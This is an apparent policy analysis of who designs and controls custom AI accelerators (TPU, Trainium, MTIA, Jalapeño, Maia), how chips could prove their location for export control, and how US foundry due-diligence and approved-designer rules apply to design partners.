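Google opened its TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. Apple, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence have used them through Google's cloud, according to Tan's remarks in CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta has also agreed to rent TPUs, perhaps 500,000 to 800,000 by 2027 if its tests go well. In all these cases, Google still controls where the chips are.

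Anthropic's case is different because Broadcom has sold it finished TPU systems directly. In December 2025, Tan identified Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Tan said the order was for "the latest TPU Ironwood racks" and that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth. In September 2026, he told investors that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood in high volume "to both Anthropic and Google".

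They don't give the number of chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the first order covered 400,000 Ironwood chips. That works out at $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. At the same price, the second order would cover another 440,000. Patel, Xie and Nishball also expected Anthropic to rent 600,000 chips through Google Cloud.

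Broadcom expects to supply far more: 1 gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic in 2026, 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i in 2027, and a further 10 gigawatts in 2028, measured by the electrical power the deployments need. Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027.

It is less clear that all of this will be sold outright. In its April filing, Broadcom wrote that Anthropic would "access" the 3.5 gigawatts due from 2027, which could mean buying or renting. By June, Broadcom was describing an April agreement for 5 gigawatts, according to a call transcript from VectorShift. The larger figure may reflect an expanded deal or a different way of counting.

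The financing also complicates ownership. In June 2026, Broadcom set up a program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for Anthropic's 1-gigawatt deployment. Thuener said that outside financial partners would "independently underwrite and capitalize the assets". If those partners own the hardware and lease it out, the legal owner of a TPU may not be Google, Broadcom or Anthropic.

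Google sells TPU systems as well. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said that the company rents out TPUs in its own cloud, sells systems for customers' data centers, and sells TPUs through a cloud computing joint venture with Blackstone (IEEE ComSoc, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, first recorded revenue from TPU system sales in the quarter ending in June 2026 (EconoTimes). In July, Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By October, Kurian was calling system sales "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

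IEEE ComSoc names Anthropic as one of Google's direct customers, so Google and Broadcom both appear to sell TPU systems to Anthropic. These could be separate purchases, or two descriptions of one arrangement in which Broadcom delivers the racks and Google supplies the software. Kurian says a TPU system includes system software and compilers, the programs that translate a customer's code for the chip. Anthropic may therefore depend on Google's software even to use hardware that Broadcom delivers.

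The buildings can belong to other companies. For the first 400,000 chips, SemiAnalysis expected the cloud company Fluidstack to install and maintain the machines in data centers supplied by TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. Google can therefore lose control of the TPUs it commissions, much as Nvidia loses control of the GPUs it sells.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon presents Trainium as its own work. *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* (Schultz), an article on Amazon's website, says the company designs its chips "from the ground up" and mentions no outside design partner. Amazon does have a substantial in-house team. For *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, Goldman (2025) visited the Austin offices of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, and saw engineers starting up chips on test boards and stress-testing them in full-size servers.

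*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), identifies the outside partners on Trainium3. Annapurna does the front-end design and licenses the SerDes from Synopsys. Alchip does the back-end and package design. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process and supplies the packaging technology. Trainium3 may also contain some interface circuits from its predecessor, though the report describes them as a minor part of the chip.

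Marvell was the main partner on Trainium2. SemiAnalysis says Marvell "designed" the chip, while Goldman calls it Annapurna's design. They could both be right if Annapurna defined the chip and Marvell did much of the later engineering, but neither source gives a full breakdown. Marvell then competed for Trainium3 with a version that put the I/O circuits on a separate die, and lost to Alchip. SemiAnalysis attributes the loss to slow development of Trainium2 and trouble with part of its package, which Alchip had to help fix.

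Trainium3 also shows how one chip can have two supply arrangements. It had two tape-outs, each with its own set of masks. Alchip owns the masks for the version called Anita and buys the components from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other version, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both but should earn less from Mariana, which SemiAnalysis expected to account for most of the volume. For most Trainium3 chips, then, Alchip does the layout but Amazon deals with the foundry.

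Amazon has confirmed that it is developing Trainium4, without naming partners. SemiAnalysis expects two versions that differ in how the chips connect to one another, with Alchip leading the back-end design of both. One would use UALink, an industry standard. The other would use Nvidia's NVLink and include an extra die to support it, so Amazon's custom accelerator would depend partly on technology from the largest seller of merchant chips. Marvell may still have a role, since its five-year agreement with Amazon covers custom AI products, though it doesn't specify a Trainium generation.

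Even the largest customers use Trainium through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and already runs its models on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to Schultz. OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Amazon keeps close technical control of the hardware. According to Goldman, Annapurna continuously monitors the chips, sets their voltages and frequencies, and automatically shuts down chips that seem likely to fail.

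### Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's Jalapeño

Broadcom clearly has a role in Meta's MTIA, but its exact tasks are not well established. In April 2026, the companies announced a partnership to deliver several generations of the chip. In September, Tan said Broadcom would deliver three generations by the end of 2027, with a total of 3 gigawatts in use through 2028. Production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendations, such as choosing which posts to show a user, were due to start the following quarter.

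TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press reports, describes Meta and Broadcom as developing MTIA together, but how they divide the architecture, RTL code and layout work is unknown. Judging by its other projects, Broadcom probably supplies the SerDes, one of its specialties. MediaTek would like some of the work after 2027. It expects revenue from a second AI chip customer in 2028, but Counterpoint Research considers an MTIA contract only a possibility.

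Recommendation is core to Meta's services, so MTIA is presumably meant for Meta's own data centers. Meta is also a customer for other companies' accelerators. For example, it has agreed to rent Google's TPUs.

OpenAI's first custom accelerator, Jalapeño, also comes from a partnership with Broadcom. The two companies have announced the chip publicly and agreed in 2025 to work together on 10 gigawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2029, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*. Broadcom began shipping Jalapeño in the quarter that ended in early August 2026. It is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, and Tan expects more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028.

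Tan attributed Jalapeño's performance to developing a chip jointly for one customer's AI models. OpenAI knows best how its models behave, so it probably shapes the architecture heavily, while Broadcom has experience turning such plans into working chips. Neither company broke down the work by task in these statements. In September 2026 the second-generation chip was close to tape-out and the third was in development, so Broadcom's role already spans three generations.

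OpenAI commissions the chip but may not own or house every unit. The financing program with Apollo and Blackstone covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tan told analysts that both companies now rely on outside cloud services but will eventually run their own data centers.

### Microsoft's Maia

The evidence is thinnest for Microsoft's Maia. The Next Web lists it alongside Amazon's Trainium among the custom chips that large cloud companies are building. Industry observers commonly link GUC to Maia, and GUC's turnkey revenue has surged recently, as it would if a large customer's chip had entered volume production. But other customers' chips could also explain the growth, so GUC's role in Maia is best treated as unconfirmed.

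### The division of labor by program

In the table, "company" means a company involved has confirmed the point, "analyst" means it rests on an analyst's account, and "press" means it rests on news reports.

| Program | Task | Firm | Headquarters | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Ironwood | Architecture | Google, with Broadcom | US | Analyst; company for joint development |
| TPU Ironwood | SerDes, back-end design and dealings with TSMC | Broadcom | US | Analyst |
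| TPU Ironwood | Delivery of finished systems to Anthropic | Broadcom | US | Company |
| TPU 8i | Design partner and supplier | Broadcom | US | Company |
| TPU 8t | Compute die and memory purchases | Google | US | Analyst |
| TPU 8t | I/O die | MediaTek | Taiwan | Analyst; Broadcom confirms MediaTek's involvement |
| TPU 8t | Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Press |
| TPU v9 | I/O design and possibly one core | MediaTek | Taiwan | Press |
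| TPU v9 | Packaging | Intel | US | Company for the technology; press for its use on this chip |
| Possible future TPU | Inference chip and memory processing unit | Marvell | US | Press, on talks only |
| Trainium2 | Overall in-house design | Amazon (Annapurna) | US | Company |
| Trainium2 | Design partner | Marvell | US | Analyst |
| Trainium3 | Front-end design | Amazon (Annapurna) | US | Analyst; company for in-house design |
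| Trainium3 | SerDes | Synopsys | US | Analyst |
| Trainium3 | Back-end design and package design | Alchip | Taiwan | Analyst |
| Trainium3 | Dealings with TSMC | Amazon for most chips, Alchip for the rest | US; Taiwan | Analyst |
| Trainium4 | Back-end design | Alchip | Taiwan | Analyst forecast |
| MTIA | Joint development | Meta and Broadcom | US | Company for the partnership; tasks unknown |
| Jalapeño | Joint development | OpenAI and Broadcom | US | Company for the partnership; tasks unknown |
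| Maia | Design partner | GUC | Taiwan | Unconfirmed |

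## Where a governance feature sits and which firm can put it there

Location verification needs six parts: a secret key unique to each chip, a root of trust that guards the key, firmware that uses the key to sign a reply, a network path out of the data center, servers at known places, and a register of where each chip should be. Nvidia could supply most of these for its own GPUs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) accordingly assigns the firmware, the keys and the servers to "chip manufacturers", and gives Nvidia and AMD as examples. No single company could supply most of the parts for a custom accelerator, so a regulator has to ask which company could supply each one.

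### How a chip proves where it is

To start a check, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The root of trust signs the number with the chip's secret key and returns the signature. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because each number is new, nobody can replay an old reply from somewhere closer to the landmark.

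The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. In optical fiber, light travels at about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses both limits. The vacuum limit always holds because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The fiber limit is tighter, but it fails if someone sends the signal by radio or satellite instead.

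Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away. If an operator holds back a 10-millisecond reply for another 10 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, rises from 1,500 to 3,000 km. No operator can make the signal travel faster than light. If a chip's paperwork places it in Kuala Lumpur but it is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, a signal from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would need nearly 17 milliseconds for the round trip, even in a straight line through a vacuum, so the landmark could not receive a reply within 10 milliseconds.

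A slow reply proves much less, since a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur could also take 17 milliseconds on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying rented GPUs, calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A workable rule therefore has to require a fast reply from the owner and treat slowness or silence as a reason to investigate. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate delay would also tend to attract attention, because it would make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide.

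The round trip also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 300 km away. The landmark can subtract those 2 milliseconds, but only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. Otherwise it could subtract too much time, and a distant chip could seem close enough to pass.

Real networks loosen the limit further. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York passes through several other European cities and travels 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are only about 7,500 km apart. The round trip through fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds, which gives a vacuum limit of more than 16,000 km and rules out very little of the Earth. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS expected that the vacuum limit would fail to confirm the location of nearby chips, perhaps more than half the time.

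A shorter implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report. In this plan, landmarks time messages to one another to measure how far a signal normally travels in a given time, which helps calibrate the location estimate. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, and the system combines the results from several landmarks into a probable region. The plan cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450.

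But calibration gives up some security because it assumes ordinary internet delays. A smuggler with a private fiber line can get shorter delays, which Avellar and Grunewald warn could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The vacuum limit still holds, and landmarks close to the chip's declared location reduce the problem because they leave less delay for an attacker to exploit.

The check also doesn't work before a chip is installed, because the chip can't reply until it has power and a network connection. For example, a regulator could learn nothing from a landmark about accelerators in Broadcom's warehouse in Malaysia.

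The timing limit applies to whatever holds the key, so a smuggler who copied a chip's key onto a laptop in Kuala Lumpur could pass the check with the laptop. To address this threat, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each GPU be recognized by its physical quirks instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Custom accelerators have a simpler version of the problem. If the key is in a security chip on the server's motherboard, the check locates the motherboard, even if someone has moved the accelerator.

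### Which firm controls each part

The commissioning firm normally chooses the root of trust, because it sets the chip's requirements. It can pick an open design such as Caliptra, license one from a vendor or accept one that its design partner offers. If it specifies only a secure startup, the partner may choose. The firm that does the back-end design then places the root of trust in the layout and connects it to its fuses and the rest of the chip. On Trainium3, Amazon's Annapurna unit would decide whether the chip has a root of trust, and Alchip would place it in the layout.

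A factory usually writes the key during testing or packaging, but the factory's owner needn't control the key. Google, for example, keeps control of this step at another company's site for Titan, a small security chip in its data center machines. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, new Titan chips receive their identities in a secure room at an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), with no people present. A machine connects each new chip to an older Titan chip called a Scribe. The new chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses, without sending it to the Scribe. The Scribe collects the matching public key, signs the record and sends it to a Google database. The Scribe loses its own signing key as soon as the power goes off, which protects the key if someone steals the Scribe.

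The OSAT thus handles the chips while Google controls their identities. Copying this method on an accelerator would leave a weaker point. Titan authenticates its record with a "class key" that is part of the RTL code, so a design partner that received an accelerator's RTL code would also receive such a key, though not the secrets of individual chips. The partner might then be able to forge a record that looks like it came from a genuine chip, unless the Scribe's signature prevented it.

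Which firm can put a governance feature in firmware depends on who holds the signing key. Google keeps the key for Titan's firmware in an offline device that several people must agree to use, and Titan checks the signature every time it starts. Google also signs the startup firmware of the processor that Titan protects. If the same arrangement applies to a TPU, Broadcom or MediaTek could write firmware that replies to landmarks, but could not install it without Google's signature. If a chip's fuses contained the partner's public key instead, the partner could sign the firmware itself. A regulator would therefore need to know whose key the chip accepts, which the partner's share of the design work doesn't reliably show.

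The host machine is the server that contains the accelerator. Most accelerators can't run the verification exchange, so the host's CPU has to run it for them. In the implementation plan, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the CPU may pass on messages that the accelerator has signed but must never be able to generate them. The host's operator can then block or delay a reply but can't forge one. The operator also has to open its firewall to the landmarks, which ordinary security settings would block.

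Google controls its own hosts down to the processor. The eighth-generation TPUs are the first to run with Google's Axion CPUs, according to heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google has less control over the Ironwood racks that Broadcom sells to Anthropic, where a company such as Fluidstack may run the machines. Two identical TPUs can therefore share a designer and a firmware signer while different firms control their hosts.

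The landmarks are the easiest part to separate from the chip. Any competent company or agency could run them, and who should do so is more a policy question than an engineering one. Transformer reports that a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used servers rented from Google's cloud.

Perhaps no single firm has all the data needed for the location register. Google's database of genuine Titan chips is a useful start, but the register also has to record who owns each accelerator and where it should be. Google has all of this for chips in its own data centers. For racks sold directly to Anthropic, Broadcom has the delivery records, while the owner or operator knows about later moves.

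The table shows the likely division of control in a split program.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What the design partner can do | Can it change after tape-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Commissioning firm, through the factory that writes it | Write it, if the contract assigns that job | Not once it is in the fuses |
| Root of trust | Commissioning firm chooses it; back-end designer places it | Supply, place and connect it | No, except for its firmware |
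| Firmware that signs the reply | Holder of the signing key, probably the commissioning firm | Write the code, but not install it without a signature | Yes |
| Host and network path | Data center operator | Little, unless it also builds the racks | Yes |
| Landmarks | Any company or agency | The same as anyone else | Yes |
| Register | Whoever collects identities and delivery records | Report deliveries of chips it sells | Yes |

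### Does the key belong to the accelerator or the host?

Titan is strong evidence that Google controls its servers, but weaker evidence about its TPUs. Titan is a separate chip on the board, between a processor and the memory that stores the processor's startup firmware. It checks that firmware and lets the processor start only if the check succeeds. Google lists machine learning accelerators among the devices that Titan can protect this way. Even then, a signature made with Titan's key would show only that the Titan chip was present, unless something else tied that chip to the accelerator.

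Google's use of OpenTitan has the same limitation. The design is open, so a company could build it into an accelerator, but Google uses it in its separate Titan chips. Google's account of how its machines start up is also about the host. According to Google, the machine can access its credential only if Titan's measurements of the firmware and later software match Google's policy.

Caliptra is closer to what a regulator would want because engineers build it into the larger chip. It gives that chip an identity and a protected key for signing statements about itself, two of the parts location verification needs. In a September 2024 description of its security hardware, Google wrote that Caliptra helps secure the firmware of chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". That statement is the most direct evidence that Google wants TPUs to be able to identify themselves, but it refers only to types of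 chips and doesn't establish that Ironwood or the TPU 8i contains Caliptra.

Google has its own reason to put the root of trust inside the accelerator. If the root of trust is on a separate security chip, an attacker with access to the board can tamper with the slow connection between that chip and the processor it protects. A built-in root of trust doesn't depend on that connection. A government worried about smuggling has the same concern, since a smuggler has the whole board and plenty of time to tamper with it.

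Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service for processing phone users' data, states that the company extended this security system to TPU hardware starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. However, the attestation it describes is for a server (a "node") and relies on factory-written keys bound to Titan. A server could pass that test without a signature from any individual TPU, so the paper does not settle whether the TPU itself can sign.

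Google also checks the results itself. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a central Google system that checks servers' attestations and issues the tokens they need to communicate. This suits a company protecting its own network, but a regulator would need to verify the signatures independently, using public keys or certificates that Google would have to provide.

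The reviewers also concluded that users have to trust whoever designs and builds the hardware, because that party could always add a hidden channel for extracting data. They describe the TPU platform as "designed and built by Google", which for Ironwood leaves out the work of Broadcom and TSMC. By the reviewers' reasoning, users also have to trust those companies to some extent.

Google's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the TPU 8tx, a system for "secure and confidential inference", as coming soon. Customers who buy confidential computing usually want proof that their data is going to genuine hardware, so the 8tx is a good candidate for a key in the accelerator itself. This is a guess, because Google has not explained where the key is.

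Nitro also gives Amazon control at the host level. It is a family of cards, a security chip and supporting software that Amazon builds into its cloud servers. The security chip protects the server's firmware, while the cards handle networking and storage. With Nitro, Amazon could relay or block location checks sent to the accelerators in a Trainium server. Nitro's presence doesn't establish whether a Trainium chip has a secret of its own. Amazon's Annapurna unit works on both Nitro and Trainium, so it would be well placed to connect the two.

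### Features for firmware and features for silicon

Firmware can add location verification to a finished chip if the chip already has a unique secret, a secure startup process, a root of trust that can sign a number sent from outside, and a path for the signature to reach the host. Nvidia's chips seem to have all four. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die and that the update wouldn't take much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the update could take as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

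It would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. IAPS had earlier estimated less than $1 million for the whole system over several years. The estimates probably differ mainly because the earlier one assumed only "several dozen" servers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With custom accelerators, Google, Amazon and Meta would each have to write and test their own firmware but could share the landmarks.

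Other features need new circuits. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a proposal to encrypt the links between accelerators so that a regulator could verify or limit how many work together. Each eighth-generation TPU can exchange data with other chips at 19.2 terabits per second, according to heise. Firmware on a small security processor couldn't encrypt data nearly that fast. The circuits would have to go next to the SerDes, which the design partner often supplies, so the partner would have far more influence over this feature than over location verification.

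Stronger protection against tampering also takes longer to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but concludes that hardware versions with strong tamper resistance still need research. Geofencing probably falls between the two. Firmware could impose the restriction, but an owner trying to defeat it would have physical access to the chip, and AI Frontiers notes that a secure version may require more extensive changes to the chip.

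Firms can also add hardware without redesigning the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside the accelerator, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. The paper estimates one to two years for development and another year for mass production and for retrofitting existing chips. With redesigned accelerators, replacing most of the chips already in use would alone take more than a year. Adding a secure processor requires the cooperation of whoever builds the boards and racks, which is sometimes the design partner, since Broadcom sells complete racks.

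Tape-out therefore shifts power from the design partner to the commissioning firm. Until then, adding a circuit takes both firms, because the commissioning firm has to want it and the partner usually has to fit it into the layout. Once the chip has taped out, the partner's access to the layout is of little use unless someone pays for new masks and another production run, but the holder of the firmware key can still change what the chip does. If Google holds that key for Ironwood and the chip has the necessary circuits, Google could add location verification to every Ironwood in service without asking Broadcom, but Broadcom would need Google's cooperation to do the same. The Chip Security Act's bar on requiring hardware changes would make this difference more important.

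Earlier design decisions still limit what the commissioning firm can do. If a chip leaves the factory without its own secret, signed firmware cannot later add one that is as hard to copy. The ninth-generation TPU is nearing tape-out, so Google and MediaTek are probably now making choices that will determine which features firmware can add in 2029 or 2030.

Fingerprinting might let a regulator avoid depending on either company's keys. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies a rented GPU from its physical characteristics and combines the result with a distance limit, without a vendor key. But someone first has to measure each chip and record its fingerprint, and a host operator can refuse to run the test. Fingerprinting would be most useful where the operator cooperates, as a large American cloud company might.

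### Several dies in one package

The TPU 8t combines a compute die from Google with an I/O die from MediaTek. Either die could contain a root of trust, so the companies have to decide which die's root of trust covers the whole package.

Which die holds the feature hardly matters for showing location alone, because the dies sit side by side in one package and a smuggler would probably destroy them by trying to separate them. It matters more for showing what kind of chip is there and for deciding who controls the reply.

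The I/O die is a convenient place for the root of trust because traffic to and from the host passes through it. If the root of trust is put there, MediaTek might choose the circuit, place it and perhaps arrange for the key, though Google could insist on its own design and keep the firmware key. But the compute die makes the package powerful enough to regulate, and a signature from the I/O die proves only that the I/O die is genuine. To authenticate the whole package, the I/O die would have to send the compute die a random number, check the signature that came back, and then sign a statement covering both dies.

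Google could instead put the main root of trust in the compute die and use the I/O die only to pass messages along. Google would then control the reply, and MediaTek's die, much like the host's CPU, could block or delay a message but not forge one. This arrangement seems better for a regulator because the key would be in the part of the package the regulator cares about most.

Google's general approach to security fits both arrangements. Google treats the package as the security boundary, distrusts the connections outside it, and describes Caliptra as protecting "each silicon package". That suggests one identity per package, but it doesn't indicate which die should hold it.

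Someone also has to record which dies are packaged together. A factory may give a die its identity while the die is still on the wafer, before anyone knows which package it will go into. The company that assembles the package is best placed to make this record. For the TPU 8t that is TSMC, and for a later TPU it may be Intel. The commissioning firm could then issue one certificate for the package. Without such a record, a register might count one accelerator twice, or list an I/O die without mentioning the compute die attached to it.

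The partners need to agree on all this before either die tapes out, because a circuit on one die can check the other only if the other has a matching circuit. Moving the root of trust from one die to the other late in a project could easily take longer than the three weeks of adjustments reported for the ninth-generation TPU.

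## What "designer" means in current US export rules

In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that processors from Phytium, a Chinese chip company, were in a supercomputer that a Chinese military research center used to simulate hypersonic flight. Phytium had hired Alchip, the Taiwanese design partner, which worked on the design and procured the chips from TSMC. Alchip knew who its customer was, but it relied on a signed statement from Phytium that the chips were not for military use. TSMC was one step further from the users, and it is unclear how much it knew.

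Within days the Commerce Department put Phytium on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can't receive US-controlled goods without a license. Alchip then stopped production for Phytium, which had accounted for nearly 40% of Alchip's 2020 revenue. Phytium wasn't on the list when Alchip did the work, so the case isn't evidence that Alchip broke a US rule, but it does show that a design partner can know a chip in great detail and still rely entirely on the customer to say how it will be used.

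The doubt about Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, was whether it was the real customer for the chips it ordered from TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei was already on the Entity List, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government, while Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, and that April Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

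TSMC must have had the complete layout of Sophgo's chip, but it apparently didn't connect the chip with Huawei in time. It's debatable whether it should have, since TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip directly for Huawei.

Both cases involved Chinese customers, and neither chip was a custom accelerator for an American cloud company, so they are poor evidence of how Broadcom or MediaTek would behave. They more strongly suggest that a foundry needs more than its customer's assurances.

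### How the presumption works

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule, took effect in January 2025 and changed what a foundry or OSAT must do before shipping an advanced chip.

The rule covers logic chips that are made on a 16/14-nanometer or finer process or have non-planar transistors. That includes every leading AI accelerator, but also the processors in recent phones and laptops. A foundry or OSAT that wants to send such a chip to another country, or transfer it within a foreign country, must presume that the chip is meant for data centers and falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the export classification for advanced AI chips. If the company can't rebut the presumption, it must meet every license requirement for a 3A090.a chip, even if the chip is a phone processor.

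The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else. When Broadcom or a server maker ships a chip, it classifies the chip by its actual performance. BIS also excluded assembled computers that have their own export classifications. BIS says the change mainly affects foundries that send chips to a chip designer or an OSAT.

A foundry can rebut the presumption with a statement from the chip's designer, if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". The statement, which can be a datasheet, must give the chip's total processing performance and its performance density (performance divided by the area of the advanced logic dies) and show that the chip is outside 3A090.a.

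The alternative is to count transistors. The company that packages the chip can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if that company is either an approved OSAT or the foundry itself, packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 text raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

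The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a package with only 300 square millimeters of silicon reaches 30 billion. This method can overstate the count considerably, so in close cases BIS lets the company run standard design software on the layout file instead.

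The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) described practical problems with the counting route in its comments on the rule. A foundry may need the OSAT's attestation before it ships a wafer, but the final package doesn't exist yet, so the OSAT can only attest to a plan. The rule also gave no guidance on "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the foundry process the wafer evenly. The association asked BIS to exclude them, and to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and the shared wafers that foundries use for prototypes.

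A designer's attestation avoids most of these problems, because it is about performance and doesn't depend on who packages the chip. It is also the only way to clear a chip with many transistors but modest computing performance.

### Why BIS relies on designers

BIS had previously left more of the judgment to the foundry. From October 2023, foundries were supposed to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire an OSAT to build it into a more powerful package.

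It was also hard for the foundry to check what its customers told it. BIS understood that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing confidential material such as a design file. Even a foundry with permission would find it hard to judge a chip's performance from that file. The Sophgo case and secrecy terms like those between VeriSilicon and ThinCI make this account plausible. The designer, by contrast, has a performance target from the start and has usually simulated the chip many times.

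But a designer that knows the answer may still lie about it. BIS wrote that this risk was "not hypothetical" and described "persistent efforts to evade" its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. So it decided to accept the word of designers that the government had vetted or that came from places it considered low-risk.

A committee of several agencies decides whether to approve a designer by reviewing the company's ownership, its record on export controls, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS won't consider a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS reasoned that such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

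The designer's job under this rule is to provide reliable information about a chip. BIS doesn't require the designer to add anything to the chip, whereas the proposed duties would require it to add governance features. A company could therefore give BIS reliable information without being able to change the chip's circuits or sign its firmware.

### Approved and authorized designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. It included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Nvidia, AMD and Intel were also on it, along with companies better known for other products, such as Boeing and Tesla. Alchip, GUC and OpenAI were not. BIS also approved 24 OSATs, including TSMC, Intel and Amkor.

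The list therefore included commissioning firms as well as design partners. For several programs, both sides were on it.

| Program | Commissioning firm | On the first list? | Design partner | On the first list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Ironwood and 8i | Google (as Alphabet) | Yes | Broadcom | Yes |
| TPU 8t | Google (as Alphabet) | Yes | MediaTek | Yes |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Yes | Alchip | No |
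| MTIA | Meta | Yes | Broadcom | Yes |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | No | Broadcom | Yes |
| Maia | Microsoft | Yes | GUC (unconfirmed) | No |

A Taiwanese firm that isn't on the list can still be an authorized designer. Under the January 2025 text, this status is open to any designer headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies and members of export control agreements. The designer can't be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have its ultimate parent there. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.

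The foundry's report names the designer and lists the types and quantities of chips the designer bought that fall under 3A090.a, or that the foundry must presume fall under it. The foundry must also fill in a questionnaire about the designer, which asks whether the company has a website, whether it is paying too much for the chips, and whether any company in its corporate family is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, among other questions. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before it goes ahead.

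Alchip and GUC appear to meet the location test easily. However, TSMC would have to vet GUC, which would be awkward because TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder.

BIS meant this easy route to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer would stay authorized after April 13, 2026 only if it had applied for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied. A designer that applied on April 13 would have lost its authorization on October 10, 2026.

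A few days before the April 13 deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026. Alchip and GUC can therefore use the authorized route until the end of 2026 without applying, as long as they meet the other conditions. If either applies on December 31, its authorization will last until June 29, 2027.

Oddly, the wording means that designers that apply earlier would also lose their authorized status earlier, because the 180 days run from the day of the application. A designer that applied on September 1, 2026 would lose its status on February 28, 2027, four months before one that applied on December 31. The rule is also unclear about whether a designer can still apply after December 31. BIS describes that date as a deadline for applications, but the text of the rule would also seem to cover a company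 that applies later.

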